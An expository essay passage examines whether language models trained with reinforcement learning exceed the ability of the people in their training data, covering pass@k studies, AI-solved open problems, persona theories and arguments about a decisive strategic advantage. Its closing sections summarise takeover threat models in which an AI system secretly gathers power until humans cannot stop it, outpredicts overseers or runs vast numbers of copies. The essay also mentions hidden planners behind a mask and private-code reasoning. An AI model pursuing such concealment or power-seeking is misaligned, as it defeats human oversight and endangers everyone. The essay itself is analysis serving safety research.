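Language models can't simply repeat this. When a Go program plays itself, one side wins every game, so it can learn from the first game onwards, however badly it plays. A language model with random weights would produce random tokens, and no realistic number of attempts would include a correct proof. Pretraining makes the model good enough that some of its attempts succeed. Reinforcement learning then builds on those successes, so it is hard to say afterwards which of the two stages the ability came from.

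### Counting a success in many attempts

Yue and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always fail if it tries once, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts (its pass@1,000). If reinforcement learning raises its chance per attempt to 80%, the model will seem to have gained a new ability on an ordinary test. Its original pass@1,000 shows that it could already find the solution before that training.

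Training can also make a model better on average while reducing the number of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might have a 5% chance of solving each problem on a test per attempt. After training, it might have a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
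| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The lines cross at about 18 attempts. The trained model is the better choice for someone who needs a right answer on the first attempt, but someone with a reliable checker and enough computing power for many attempts might prefer the base model.

Lucky guesses can inflate these figures. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a 0.1% chance of being right per attempt and would hit the right answer to about 63% of the problems if it had 1,000 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems. In GSM8K, a set of school-level questions, the base model found right answers to 25 problems that it usually got wrong, and its reasoning was correct in at least one attempt at 24 of them. The figure for the trained model was 23 out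 of 25. Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test.

### The case for drawing out

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, plus Llama-3.1-8B. They compared these with versions that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Some trained models led by nearly 30% at one attempt and still fell behind with more attempts. Tests of programming and of mathematics problems with pictures showed the same pattern.

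Yue and colleagues found that a base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version could. They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found them about as probable as the answers the base model itself tended to write. They measured this on only two problems, so it adds little to the comparison of which problems each model solved.

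In one training run, the share of training problems that the model solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Training had led the model to use methods that already worked for it more often and to try rarer ones less often. Sampling more randomly from the trained model recovered only part of the loss. Silver and colleagues found a similar effect in the first AlphaGo. The network trained only to imitate people played worse than the one trained further with reinforcement learning, but it guided the search better, presumably because human players suggest a wider range of promising moves.

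Six training methods gave nearly the same result. In each case, the trained model's score with one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. So even if reinforcement learning only draws out what a model can already do, these methods left much of that ability unused. Yue and colleagues also cite several studies suggesting that the base model is the source of the habit of stopping to reconsider, which people often credit to reinforcement learning.

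Distillation, in which a small model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, extended the range of problems the small model could solve. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better than its base model however many attempts they were given. Imitation raised the model's limit where reinforcement learning had not, but this doesn't show where the teacher's ability came from. DeepSeek-R1 had gone through extensive reinforcement learning and was also far larger than its student.

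### Why the question is partly one of degree

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers practised it in 2025, does not give models fundamentally new ways of reasoning. Their evidence is good for the models they tested, but those models were small by current standards and some of the training was brief. One of the programming models, for example, trained on 12,000 problems. They leave open whether much more training would give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

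The idea that a solution was "already present" in the base model also has a problem. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so it would eventually write any proof given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. That reply works for short competition problems but not for long tasks.

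Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of getting them all right is about 8 in 10³¹. At a billion attempts a second, it would need about 28 trillion years for an even chance of a single success. If reinforcement learning makes each step 99% reliable, the model completes the task in 37% of its attempts. At the level of single steps, training has only made the model more reliable at what it could already do, but pass@*k* at any practical *k* would show a completely new ability. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more for what a character can do, because a character can't use a plan that it will never complete in practice.

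If all eight attempts at a problem fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from them. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, so training on it directly is almost useless. The same model solves a two-step problem once in four attempts. If the developers start with short problems and the model becomes 95% reliable at each step, it will solve 36% of the 20-step problems at the first attempt, and it can then learn from those successes. Ordering tasks from easy to hard is called a curriculum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

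The best-known evidence on that side comes from longer training. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model failed however many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On mathematics tests where it was already strong, training did much less to widen the range of problems it could solve. This would partly reconcile the two results, since Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which the Qwen models' pretraining had covered well. But the puzzles have fixed rules, so the model might have learned a separate procedure for each kind rather than learning to reason better in general.

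Other work suggests that methods absent from pretraining are hard to add later. In *All Code, No Thought* (2025), Guo, Sleight and Roger trained and prompted models to write their reasoning in 28 ciphers. The models reasoned well in ciphers that are common online, such as one that shifts each letter by 13 places. In rarer ciphers they were less accurate at mathematics, even when they could translate the cipher into English accurately, and they improved only slowly with more training examples. However, the models were trained to imitate these examples, and a model might learn a cipher faster if it were rewarded for using it.

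These studies suggest that brief reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of problem mostly makes existing ability reliable, but that longer training, starting with tasks the model can sometimes do, can produce abilities that the base model would not have shown in any practical number of attempts. None of the experiments used models near the frontier of 2026, whose results are much harder to explain as the kind of hidden ability a small model might have.

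### Results that no author had produced

An unsolved problem is a good test of the ceiling claim because the training data can't contain the solution. But it has to be a problem that many of the best people in the field have tried and failed to solve, since graduate students regularly prove new theorems without exceeding their teachers.

The most famous of these was the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, which tightly bounds how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a simple estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by the next day dozens of people had compiled the proof and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right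 statement. Several separate checkers then accepted it, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

In December, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by one of its internal models. Topologists already knew that any space with certain basic properties of the four-dimensional sphere can be matched to it continuously. The conjecture was that the match can always be smooth, with no creases or corners. A single "exotic" sphere that matches continuously but never smoothly is enough to disprove it (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). The model constructed one, and the proof checker Lean accepted the central theorem.

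In October, a single new algorithm refuted two long-held assumptions about basic problems in computer science. The first problem, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take time proportional to *n*² for a list of *n* numbers, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They had assumed the same about *n*³ for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* points in a network. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The exponents fall to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The result matters for theory rather than practice, since the first change would save only about 1% of the time on a list of a million numbers, even if the new method had no extra costs. Fischer (2026) points out in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness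 for Geometric Problems* that a large body of work had used these assumptions to argue that other problems were hard, and that those arguments no longer count as evidence.

This case is particularly hard to reconcile with the ceiling claim because the model had to find something that the literature gave it good reason not to look for. A model that only imitated what experts write about 3SUM would have treated the problem as hard, since so many papers rely on that assumption. A majority vote among their authors would have given the same answer.

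A few famous results might be exceptions, so a count is useful. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four. AI solved some of them alone, and people solved others with heavy AI assistance. How often papers mention a problem is only a rough guide to its difficulty, but the ranking does exclude easy problems that nobody had bothered to solve.

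In these fields, AI systems have exceeded the ability shown by any author in their training data. The ceiling claim is therefore false for the whole system, including its post-training, tools and working time. It could still be true for a base model that answers immediately. Whether the trained system still counts as a character is a separate question.

The systems also fail often. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases, though it has since withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. The model is superhuman in the sense that no mathematician has ever solved so many open problems across so many fields, but it made no publishable progress on about nine in ten of the 4,000.

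### Old methods in new places

Several of these results rely heavily on human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding his favorite technique, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two of the October problems. The technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics. Sauer thought the two problems could hardly be further apart and called the solutions deeply creative. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) traces the key step of the 3SUM algorithm to modified versions of techniques from 1981 and 1982. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist's view that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

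This looks like what Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization, in which a model combines things that different authors know. Their small models combined two facts about a film, while these systems combined techniques from research papers that few people could follow. This suggests that pretraining contributed a great deal, since most of the techniques would have appeared in the pretraining data. But knowing every technique isn't enough to know which one to use or how to modify it. Matrix methods from the early 1980s were available to everyone who worked on 3SUM, but for decades nobody saw how to adapt them.

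People could understand the 3SUM result and improve on it. Within about six weeks, Chan and colleagues had found a different algorithm that avoids matrix multiplication and takes about five pages to explain. Their success suggests that the problem was within human reach and that the model's advantage lay in finding an initial approach. The Riemann proof may be harder to understand and improve on. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, has begun a human-readable account with the help of AI models, but its second draft still rests on 13 unproved hypotheses that stand in for parts of the Lean proof.

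### Prediction, reinforcement learning or search

Search probably explains a good part of the results, though its share varies. In September, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). If every agent ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or 440 years for a mathematician who works 2,000 hours a year. A group of people with that much total time might have solved it too.

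The October results took far less computing. Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which they estimate very roughly cost between $100 and $1,000. That rules out a swarm of thousands of agents for each problem. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying a huge number of cases. djbinder found that, among the 300 best-known problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

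A person directed much of the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the work from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might fit together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Because the Riemann proof came from an expert and a model working together, the October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

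Checking must have played a large part as well. If a model wrote 17 million lines, each with a 99.999% chance of being right, and couldn't detect its mistakes, its chance of producing a flawless proof would be less than 1 in 10⁷³. A proof of that length is feasible only if the system can test pieces as it goes and repair the ones that fail, as Lean allows. Pass@*k* is therefore a poor model of this kind of work, because it measures success across independent attempts at the whole problem, while a system with a checker can keep every part that succeeds.

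DeepMind tested its Go program AlphaGo Zero with and without search, which shows how much search contributed during play. The strongest version had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Search had also helped train the network, so the 3,055 rating does not show how well the network would have played if it had been trained without search.

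A similar experiment on a language model would give its base version the same problems, tools and amount of computation as the trained version. Prediction and search would explain most of the trained version's success if the base version solved nearly as many problems, and reinforcement learning would explain most of it if the base version solved almost none. The developers have not disclosed enough for outsiders to work this out. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts and condensed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its 372 results. They object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces".

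Even that experiment would leave some doubt, because recent pretraining data probably include a lot of text by earlier models that had been through reinforcement learning. A base model trained on that text could learn methods by imitation that an earlier model discovered by trial and error.

The answer affects where to expect superhuman ability next. If most of that ability comes from prediction, it should extend to any subject with a large literature, including those where nobody can check answers quickly. If most of it comes from reinforcement learning and search, progress should be fastest where checking is easy and reliable, as in mathematics and programming, and slower in subjects such as diplomacy, where a single test of a plan can take years.

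## Whether a system trained past human ability is still playing a character

Reinforcement learning can make a language model better at a task than anyone whose text it learned from. The resulting system might still be generating a character, or it might work in some other way and only talk like one. If all of its abilities belong to a character, testing that character thoroughly should reveal them. Otherwise, the tests may miss some.

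### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues make the most detailed case that today's assistants are still characters, which they call personas. In their theory, pretraining teaches a network to generate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and AIs from films. A base model that continues a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" could therefore produce many different Assistants, some helpful and some rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is then evidence about who the Assistant is. If developers train the model to give answer *y* to question *x*, Assistants who would give that answer become more probable.

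This theory explains some odd results. For example, when researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and stated that the United States had 38 states. Suppose that before this training, the network gives a modern Assistant a probability of 99.9% and a 19th-century one 0.1%, and that the modern one uses an archaic bird name 1% of the time and the 19th-century one 90% of the time. Each archaic name in training then multiplies the odds of the 19th-century Assistant by 90, so its probability rises to about 8% after one name and 89% after two. The network then gives this Assistant the other beliefs that a 19th-century speaker would usually have.

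New skills are harder to explain in this way. Assistants can search the web or run programs by writing requests in a fixed format, which software then carries out. Anthropic invented its format for its own models, so nobody in the pretraining data knew it. Marks and colleagues use this example to show that their theory allows for new abilities. In their account, the network learns in post-training that the Assistant knows the format, much as a novelist might decide that a character speaks Portuguese, and it still generates the Assistant as a character.

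Strictly speaking, this is more than selection. Updating on evidence multiplies the probability of each possible Assistant by some factor, so an Assistant with zero probability stays at zero. If no character from pretraining knows the tool format, no amount of evidence can select one who does, so training must have extended a character. In a shorter summary of the theory, Marks and colleagues write that post-training refines the Assistant "roughly within the space of existing personas". A tool format is a small extension, but a method of proof that no mathematician has used would be a large one. The theory doesn't specify the point at which the result stops being a character.

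The theory puts no ceiling on ability, but it also predicts little about it. It predicts what kind of answer the network will try to generate, while the quality of the answer depends on what the network can do. Marks and colleagues make the same point about failure, using the example of models that are good at advanced mathematics but have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a mistake few educated people would make. They compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. They think many of the Assistant's stranger mistakes are like the second case, where the network is trying to generate a competent person and failing. By the same reasoning, when the Assistant does something no person could do, the explanation is the network's power, which janus described as the limit on every character.

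### Why training would reuse characters

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect characters to survive post-training. One is that post-training may mostly draw out skills that the base model already has. They think the extent of this is poorly understood, and experiments on what reinforcement learning adds have had mixed results. They cite work by Donoway and colleagues in which small pretrained models seem to have learned to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

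The other reason is that reusing characters is easy. To predict text about people, a network has to predict how people with many different beliefs pursue many different goals. Pretraining therefore produces general machinery for goal-directed behavior, with goals and beliefs as adjustable settings. Post-training then consists almost entirely of dialogues in which the Assistant acts as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. Adjusting those settings is a simple way to fit the dialogues, so training is unlikely to build a second planner. Marks and colleagues compare this to vertebrate evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones to many uses instead of growing new limbs.

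Some evidence from inside the networks supports this. Researchers can break down a network's internal numbers into features, patterns that each correspond to a concept such as sarcasm or secrecy. Most features mean the same thing before and after post-training, and in one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% were specific to the post-trained model. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found an internal direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction also exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

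Training may reuse fewer existing features than this evidence suggests. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features a network learned from human text may be easier for people to recognize than those it developed later. A count of features is also weak evidence about ability, because a few new ones could matter a great deal if they control how the model searches for a proof.

Networks can become superhuman without any characters, as AlphaGo Zero did. Marks and colleagues accept this, and claim only that a network that already contains characters will tend to build on them.

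They expect both reasons to weaken in some circumstances. Much heavier post-training gives a network more opportunity to learn things from scratch. Very unfamiliar work might also be hard to learn by adapting a character. Their examples are an AI that takes in genomic data or readings from industrial sensors, and one that directly runs equipment in hundreds of factories at once. No person has done work like this, so knowing how people behave would help the network less.

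Training on tasks with automatic checkers might have a similar effect even when the subject is familiar. A person who rates a chatbot's reply may prefer one that sounds like a thoughtful human. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, however strange, so although the model starts out reasoning like a person, it gets no extra reward for continuing to do so.

Marks and colleagues report that developers greatly increased post-training during 2025. Their impression was that their theory remained no worse a guide to how assistants behave, but they didn't measure this. They published the report in February 2026, months before AI systems began to solve famous open problems in large numbers.

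### Whether a character must have roughly human ability

In an online discussion before the theory appeared in full, a critic argued that the most capable systems will not be characters at all. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A system that plays a character stays close to its pretraining data.
2. The pretraining data mostly shows human ability.
3. So a system that plays a character has roughly human ability.
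4. A system that could overpower humanity would need much more than human ability.
5. So a system that could overpower humanity would not be playing a character.

The third step is a version of the ceiling claim, and it depends on what "close" means. The evidence that assistants stay close to their data is mainly about personality and manner, and it does not imply that their abilities stay close too. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Such a model can present itself as a person would and still recall far more facts than any person.

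In a base model, a character's manner and ability go together, because the model predicts mistakes that match the speaker's apparent skill, as Karvonen's chess network did. A base model generating a likeable, somewhat disorganized professor should also generate a professor's errors. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks penalizes those errors but need not penalize the professor's manner. With enough training, the network should generate someone who sounds like the professor but is right much more often.

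The link could also work in the opposite direction, with ability changing personality. The bird names show that the network infers what a whole speaker is like from a few details. If very few characters in the data are superhumanly good at mathematics, and most of those are fictional AIs, training a model to be that good might make its Assistant more like them in other ways, so that it would still be a character but a less human one.

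The critic's further reason concerns how a character thinks. Someone who plays a ruthless schemer reproduces the way schemers think in books and films, and those habits of thought weren't selected for being good at gaining power. Reinforcement learning does select for what works, so a system that plans extremely well probably owes its planning to that selection rather than to a role. This seems to show that imitation alone is unlikely to produce the best planners. But it doesn't show that a planner improved by reinforcement learning stops being a character, because training may have improved the thinking of a character that was already there.

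Another participant in the discussion made roughly that reply. Predicting people requires predicting how they pursue goals, so most of a base model's capacity for goal-directed behavior lies in the machinery that generates characters. On this view, reinforcement learning will expand that machinery and is unlikely to create a new center of agency. A system that became dangerously capable in this way would still be built around a character, though perhaps one that training had distorted.

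This reply leaves open whether the system thinks like anyone in its data, as the forelimb comparison shows. A bat's wing has the same bones as a human arm because both descend from the limb of an animal that could not fly, but that descent does not limit what the limb can do. In the same way, a system might descend from a character and yet think like nobody in the data. Whether it is "still a character" depends on whether the term refers to its origin or to its resemblance to the characters in its data. Knowing its origin would help researchers understand the network's structure, but they could use what they know about people to predict its abilities only if it resembled those characters.

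Users of early models had to word their prompts carefully, because small changes could make the answers much worse. The critic took the disappearance of this problem as a sign that assistants have moved away from their pretraining data. The person who made the reply about the core thought it showed the reverse, since a model that understands an ordinary request responds more like a person than one that needs a special formula. A base model can continue a badly worded request as many kinds of document, and post-training makes it respond consistently as a competent Assistant. This is true wherever the competence comes from, so the change fits both accounts.

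Adele Lopez, who writes on the same forum, takes a position between these two. She thinks reasoning about language models as if they were people works fairly well, because the models learned to predict people. But she warns that the models are not faithful simulations, that it is unclear which human traits have carried over correctly, and that anyone who relies on the comparison will have blind spots that are hard to foresee. She also thinks post-training does something much weirder than select a character.

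### An Assistant with no precedent

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 forum post, accepts the persona selection model but argues that it will fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The post compares a base model to a market in which many small predictors bet on the next token. During pretraining, predictors that do badly lose their money. Post-training then moves money among the predictors that remain. A few examples are enough to make the Assistant helpful because the predictors that predict helpful replies already have plenty of money.

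Reinforcement learning also shifts influence from the predictors behind failed chains of reasoning to those behind successful ones. The post describes a very simple kind of reasoning that this could strengthen. The model writes an answer, then "wait", then a different answer, repeats this a few times and picks the best one. To do so, it must avoid repeating itself, stop at some point and compare each answer with the question, and these skills don't depend on which character is supposed to be speaking.

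A character can still affect both which answers the model proposes and which one it chooses. In the post's example, a robot is making coffee when a baby gets in its way. A friendly character would not propose kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it came up.

On this account, much of a system's ability is separate from its character. Suppose a character proposes the right answer 10% of the time and always recognizes it. With 20 independent proposals, it succeeds 88% of the time, although neither its personality nor the quality of each proposal has changed. According to the post, further training would probably turn this simple loop into something more like the tree search that Go programs use.

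The post argues that the system will eventually need concepts that nobody in its training data had. One example, using made-up words, is what a very virtuous character of 2026 would think about "plorking" humanity's "greenge". The network has no example of a superintelligent Assistant in its data, so it has to extrapolate one. The post's main worry is what such a system would want, since training on programming and mathematics is very different from how people develop values.

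The lack of examples matters less for ability. A base model asked to play a superintelligent character can only extrapolate, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever solves more problems, whether or not the network can predict how a superintelligence would behave. The network has to extrapolate only where the checker can't grade its output, which includes the Assistant's manner, its judgment in unfamiliar situations and its ability at tasks that nobody can score.

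A commenter on the post doubted there would be such a leap. Developers alternate between training a model's character and training its abilities, so the model never suddenly has to predict what a superintelligence is like. The traits that training has already strengthened should mostly persist as ability grows. Another commenter noted that people who made themselves much smarter would have no example to follow either.

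Later models will also have less to extrapolate, because their training data will contain more text by and about capable AI systems. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier assistants already seems to influence the characters that newer models play. Such text helps only if each generation is not too far ahead of the last.

### Where the extra ability resides

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what lies behind the Assistant. They use these views mainly to ask whose goals an AI system pursues, but each view also implies where ability beyond that of any character in the training data would reside.

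In the **operating system** view, the network is a neutral engine that runs characters. Post-training can improve the machinery that generates them and add simple parts, such as a filter that blocks certain content, but it doesn't create a separate planner. All the extra planning ability is therefore in that machinery, and a superhuman plan belongs to the Assistant in the same sense that an action in a story belongs to the character who takes it.

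In the **router** view, post-training also produces a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, while Bob's knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character would be lying, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Games.

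Switching between characters can also make a system more capable than any one of them. A router that always picked the right specialist would score 90% on the test where the lawyer and the cryptographer each scored 60%. It could answer a question that neither specialist can answer only if it could split the question into parts and give each part to the right one. Marks and colleagues suppose that the router is much less sophisticated than the characters, and that it may choose badly in situations unlike those in training. So a router could explain why a system is unusually broad, but it doesn't explain a single deep proof well.

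The **shoggoth** view is named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, which people who write about AI often draw wearing a smiling mask. In this view, the planner is the network itself and the Assistant is the mask. The extra ability belongs to the network, which is not a character and need not think like one. The Assistant shows only as much of this ability as its role calls for, so even a careful study of the Assistant could greatly underestimate the system.

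Much of a model's ability fits none of these descriptions well. For example, a network can use the same knowledge of chemistry or skill at long division for every character. The three views differ mainly over planning, which means choosing steps towards a goal and changing them when they fail. Each view could be right about different tasks. A model might use the machinery that generates characters to plan a conversation, but search for a proof with a procedure it learned almost entirely from a checker.

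### Observations that would tell these views apart

Researchers could test these views by switching off the parts of a network that are most active during superhuman planning, or by observing what the network does outside its usual role.

| Test | Operating system | Router | Shoggoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the parts most active in superhuman planning | Other characters plan worse too | Each character keeps its own skills, but the system often picks the wrong one | Ordinary characters plan as before, and the extra ability disappears |
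| Track which character the network represents during a long, varied problem | The same character throughout | Abrupt changes between kinds of subproblem | Little connection between the character and the quality of the plan |
| Give the network text that is not a dialogue | It continues the text as a base model would | It continues the text as a base model would | It may show signs of the same planner at work |

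Nobody seems to have run the first two tests on a system that plans beyond human ability, but there is some evidence on the third. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a dialogue. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued the text as if it were part of a data file for a programming notebook, much as a base model might. They also cite a study in which assistants made to repeat one word many times eventually produced text resembling their pretraining data. In both cases, ordinary text prediction appeared when the Assistant was absent, with no sign of a hidden planner. This counts against the more extreme shoggoth views, though a request for a poem would not reveal a planner that became active only on hard problems.

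Another experiment shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heads meant a simple probability question about dice, and tails a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They stopped the text just before the result and let the model finish the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, the post-trained model consistently favored the task that the Assistant prefers, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

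A pure predictor of coin tosses would not do this. But the result is compatible with a planner behind the Assistant that shares its preferences, and also with the Assistant's traits carrying over into everything the network writes. Skills might carry over in the same way. In Balog and Bakken's study, models playing schoolchildren did far too well on a reading test. Their ability at the test might not depend on the character, or the Assistant's competence might have carried over into the pupil. Researchers would have to look inside the network as well as at its answers to tell these explanations apart.

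A model's descriptions of itself are weaker evidence. OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3-mini sometimes referred to its role as ChatGPT in its chain of thought. After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers in a narrow subject, it sometimes "misremembered" its role as that of a different, badly behaved character. So even a model trained to reason at length can describe itself as a character, and which character it describes can change along with its behavior. This doesn't show that the character did the reasoning, since a system could describe itself this way while solving problems some other way.

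The chain of thought may be more informative about how the model solves problems. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether a network treats this text as the Assistant's thoughts or as a calculation that helps it work out what the Assistant will say. If the text is the Assistant's thoughts, it should stay readable, because characters in human writing think in human language. Developers could track how readable the reasoning remains as a model passes human ability at a task. If the reasoning turned into a private code that let the model solve more problems, and translating it back into ordinary language made the model worse, at least part of the extra ability would probably not belong to a character. Readable reasoning would be weaker evidence that the extra ability does belong to a character, because the network could still do important computation in its layers without writing it down.

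## When a character is capable enough for a decisive advantage

A system's extra ability is most dangerous if it is enough to overpower everyone who might object, whether that ability belongs to its Assistant or to the network behind it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of how this could happen in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He says a system has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources would let it dominate the world. He lists six abilities that could produce such a lead: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. In his main scenario, the system first makes itself more intelligent, then prepares in secret while people could still stop it, and acts openly only when they no longer can.

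Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, set out the conditions more exactly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He worries about systems that combine three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as science, engineering, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model accurately represents what the system could do if it gained and kept power over people.

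Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Developers build a system that makes plans and understands what power would allow it to do.
2. Its goals conflict with what people want, so it seeks power over them.
3. It is better than the people and institutions opposing it at enough of the skills that bring power.
4. It therefore gains a decisive advantage.

A character of ordinary human ability can satisfy the first step, since many people make plans and understand how power is useful. The second step concerns goals rather than capability, so the ceiling claim is an objection only to the third step.

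Carlsmith's definition does not require a system to plan better than people. A system that planned like an average manager but outperformed every human engineer would meet it. Bostrom's scenario is more demanding because his system starts with almost no money, machines or allies. It has to get them from people who would switch it off if they understood what it was doing, so it must predict their reactions better than they predict its actions. The argument therefore needs a character that plans better than people when a single system starts out weak, but it may not need one if the system is far ahead in some other skill or if there are very many systems.

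Hubinger and colleagues describe a pure predictor as making no plans of its own. It would not, for example, turn the world into a supercomputer to predict better unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. If they are right, only the characters plan, so a limit on how well characters can plan also limits the system.

### Skill, speed and numbers

Bostrom distinguishes three ways to exceed human intelligence. A system can think better than people, think equally well but much faster, or consist of many minds that achieve more together than any of them could alone. Only the first requires a character more skilled than people.

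Speed gives a planner more time to think. A character that thinks 50 times as fast as a person does 40 hours of thinking in 48 minutes, so it could rework its whole plan while its opponents were in a meeting. But it would still miss any idea that an equally able person would miss after 40 hours of thinking.

Having many workers helps most when the work divides into separate parts, as a search for security holes does, and less when the task is to choose a single good move. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their side's moves over the internet.

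Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run a large grant-making foundation, argued in 2022 that numbers could nevertheless be enough. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines a system that can do roughly any intellectual work that a person could do remotely, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers used for training could then supply

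10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years,

of running time. Their owner could run some 300 million copies for a year, which is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies also need no sleep. If each works all 8,760 hours of the year and a person works 2,000, they do as much as 1.4 billion people. They could then earn money to rent more computers, and research ways to run more copies on each one.

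There may be enough hardware to run that many copies before models have the necessary skill. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents that could soon exist. This assumes that they run on cheap models, which are much less capable than Karnofsky's system. A later issue by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reports that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. If total capacity grew at the same rate, enough capacity for 100 million copies would grow to enough for a billion in two and a half years, even if the models became no cheaper to run.

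### Objections to the case from numbers

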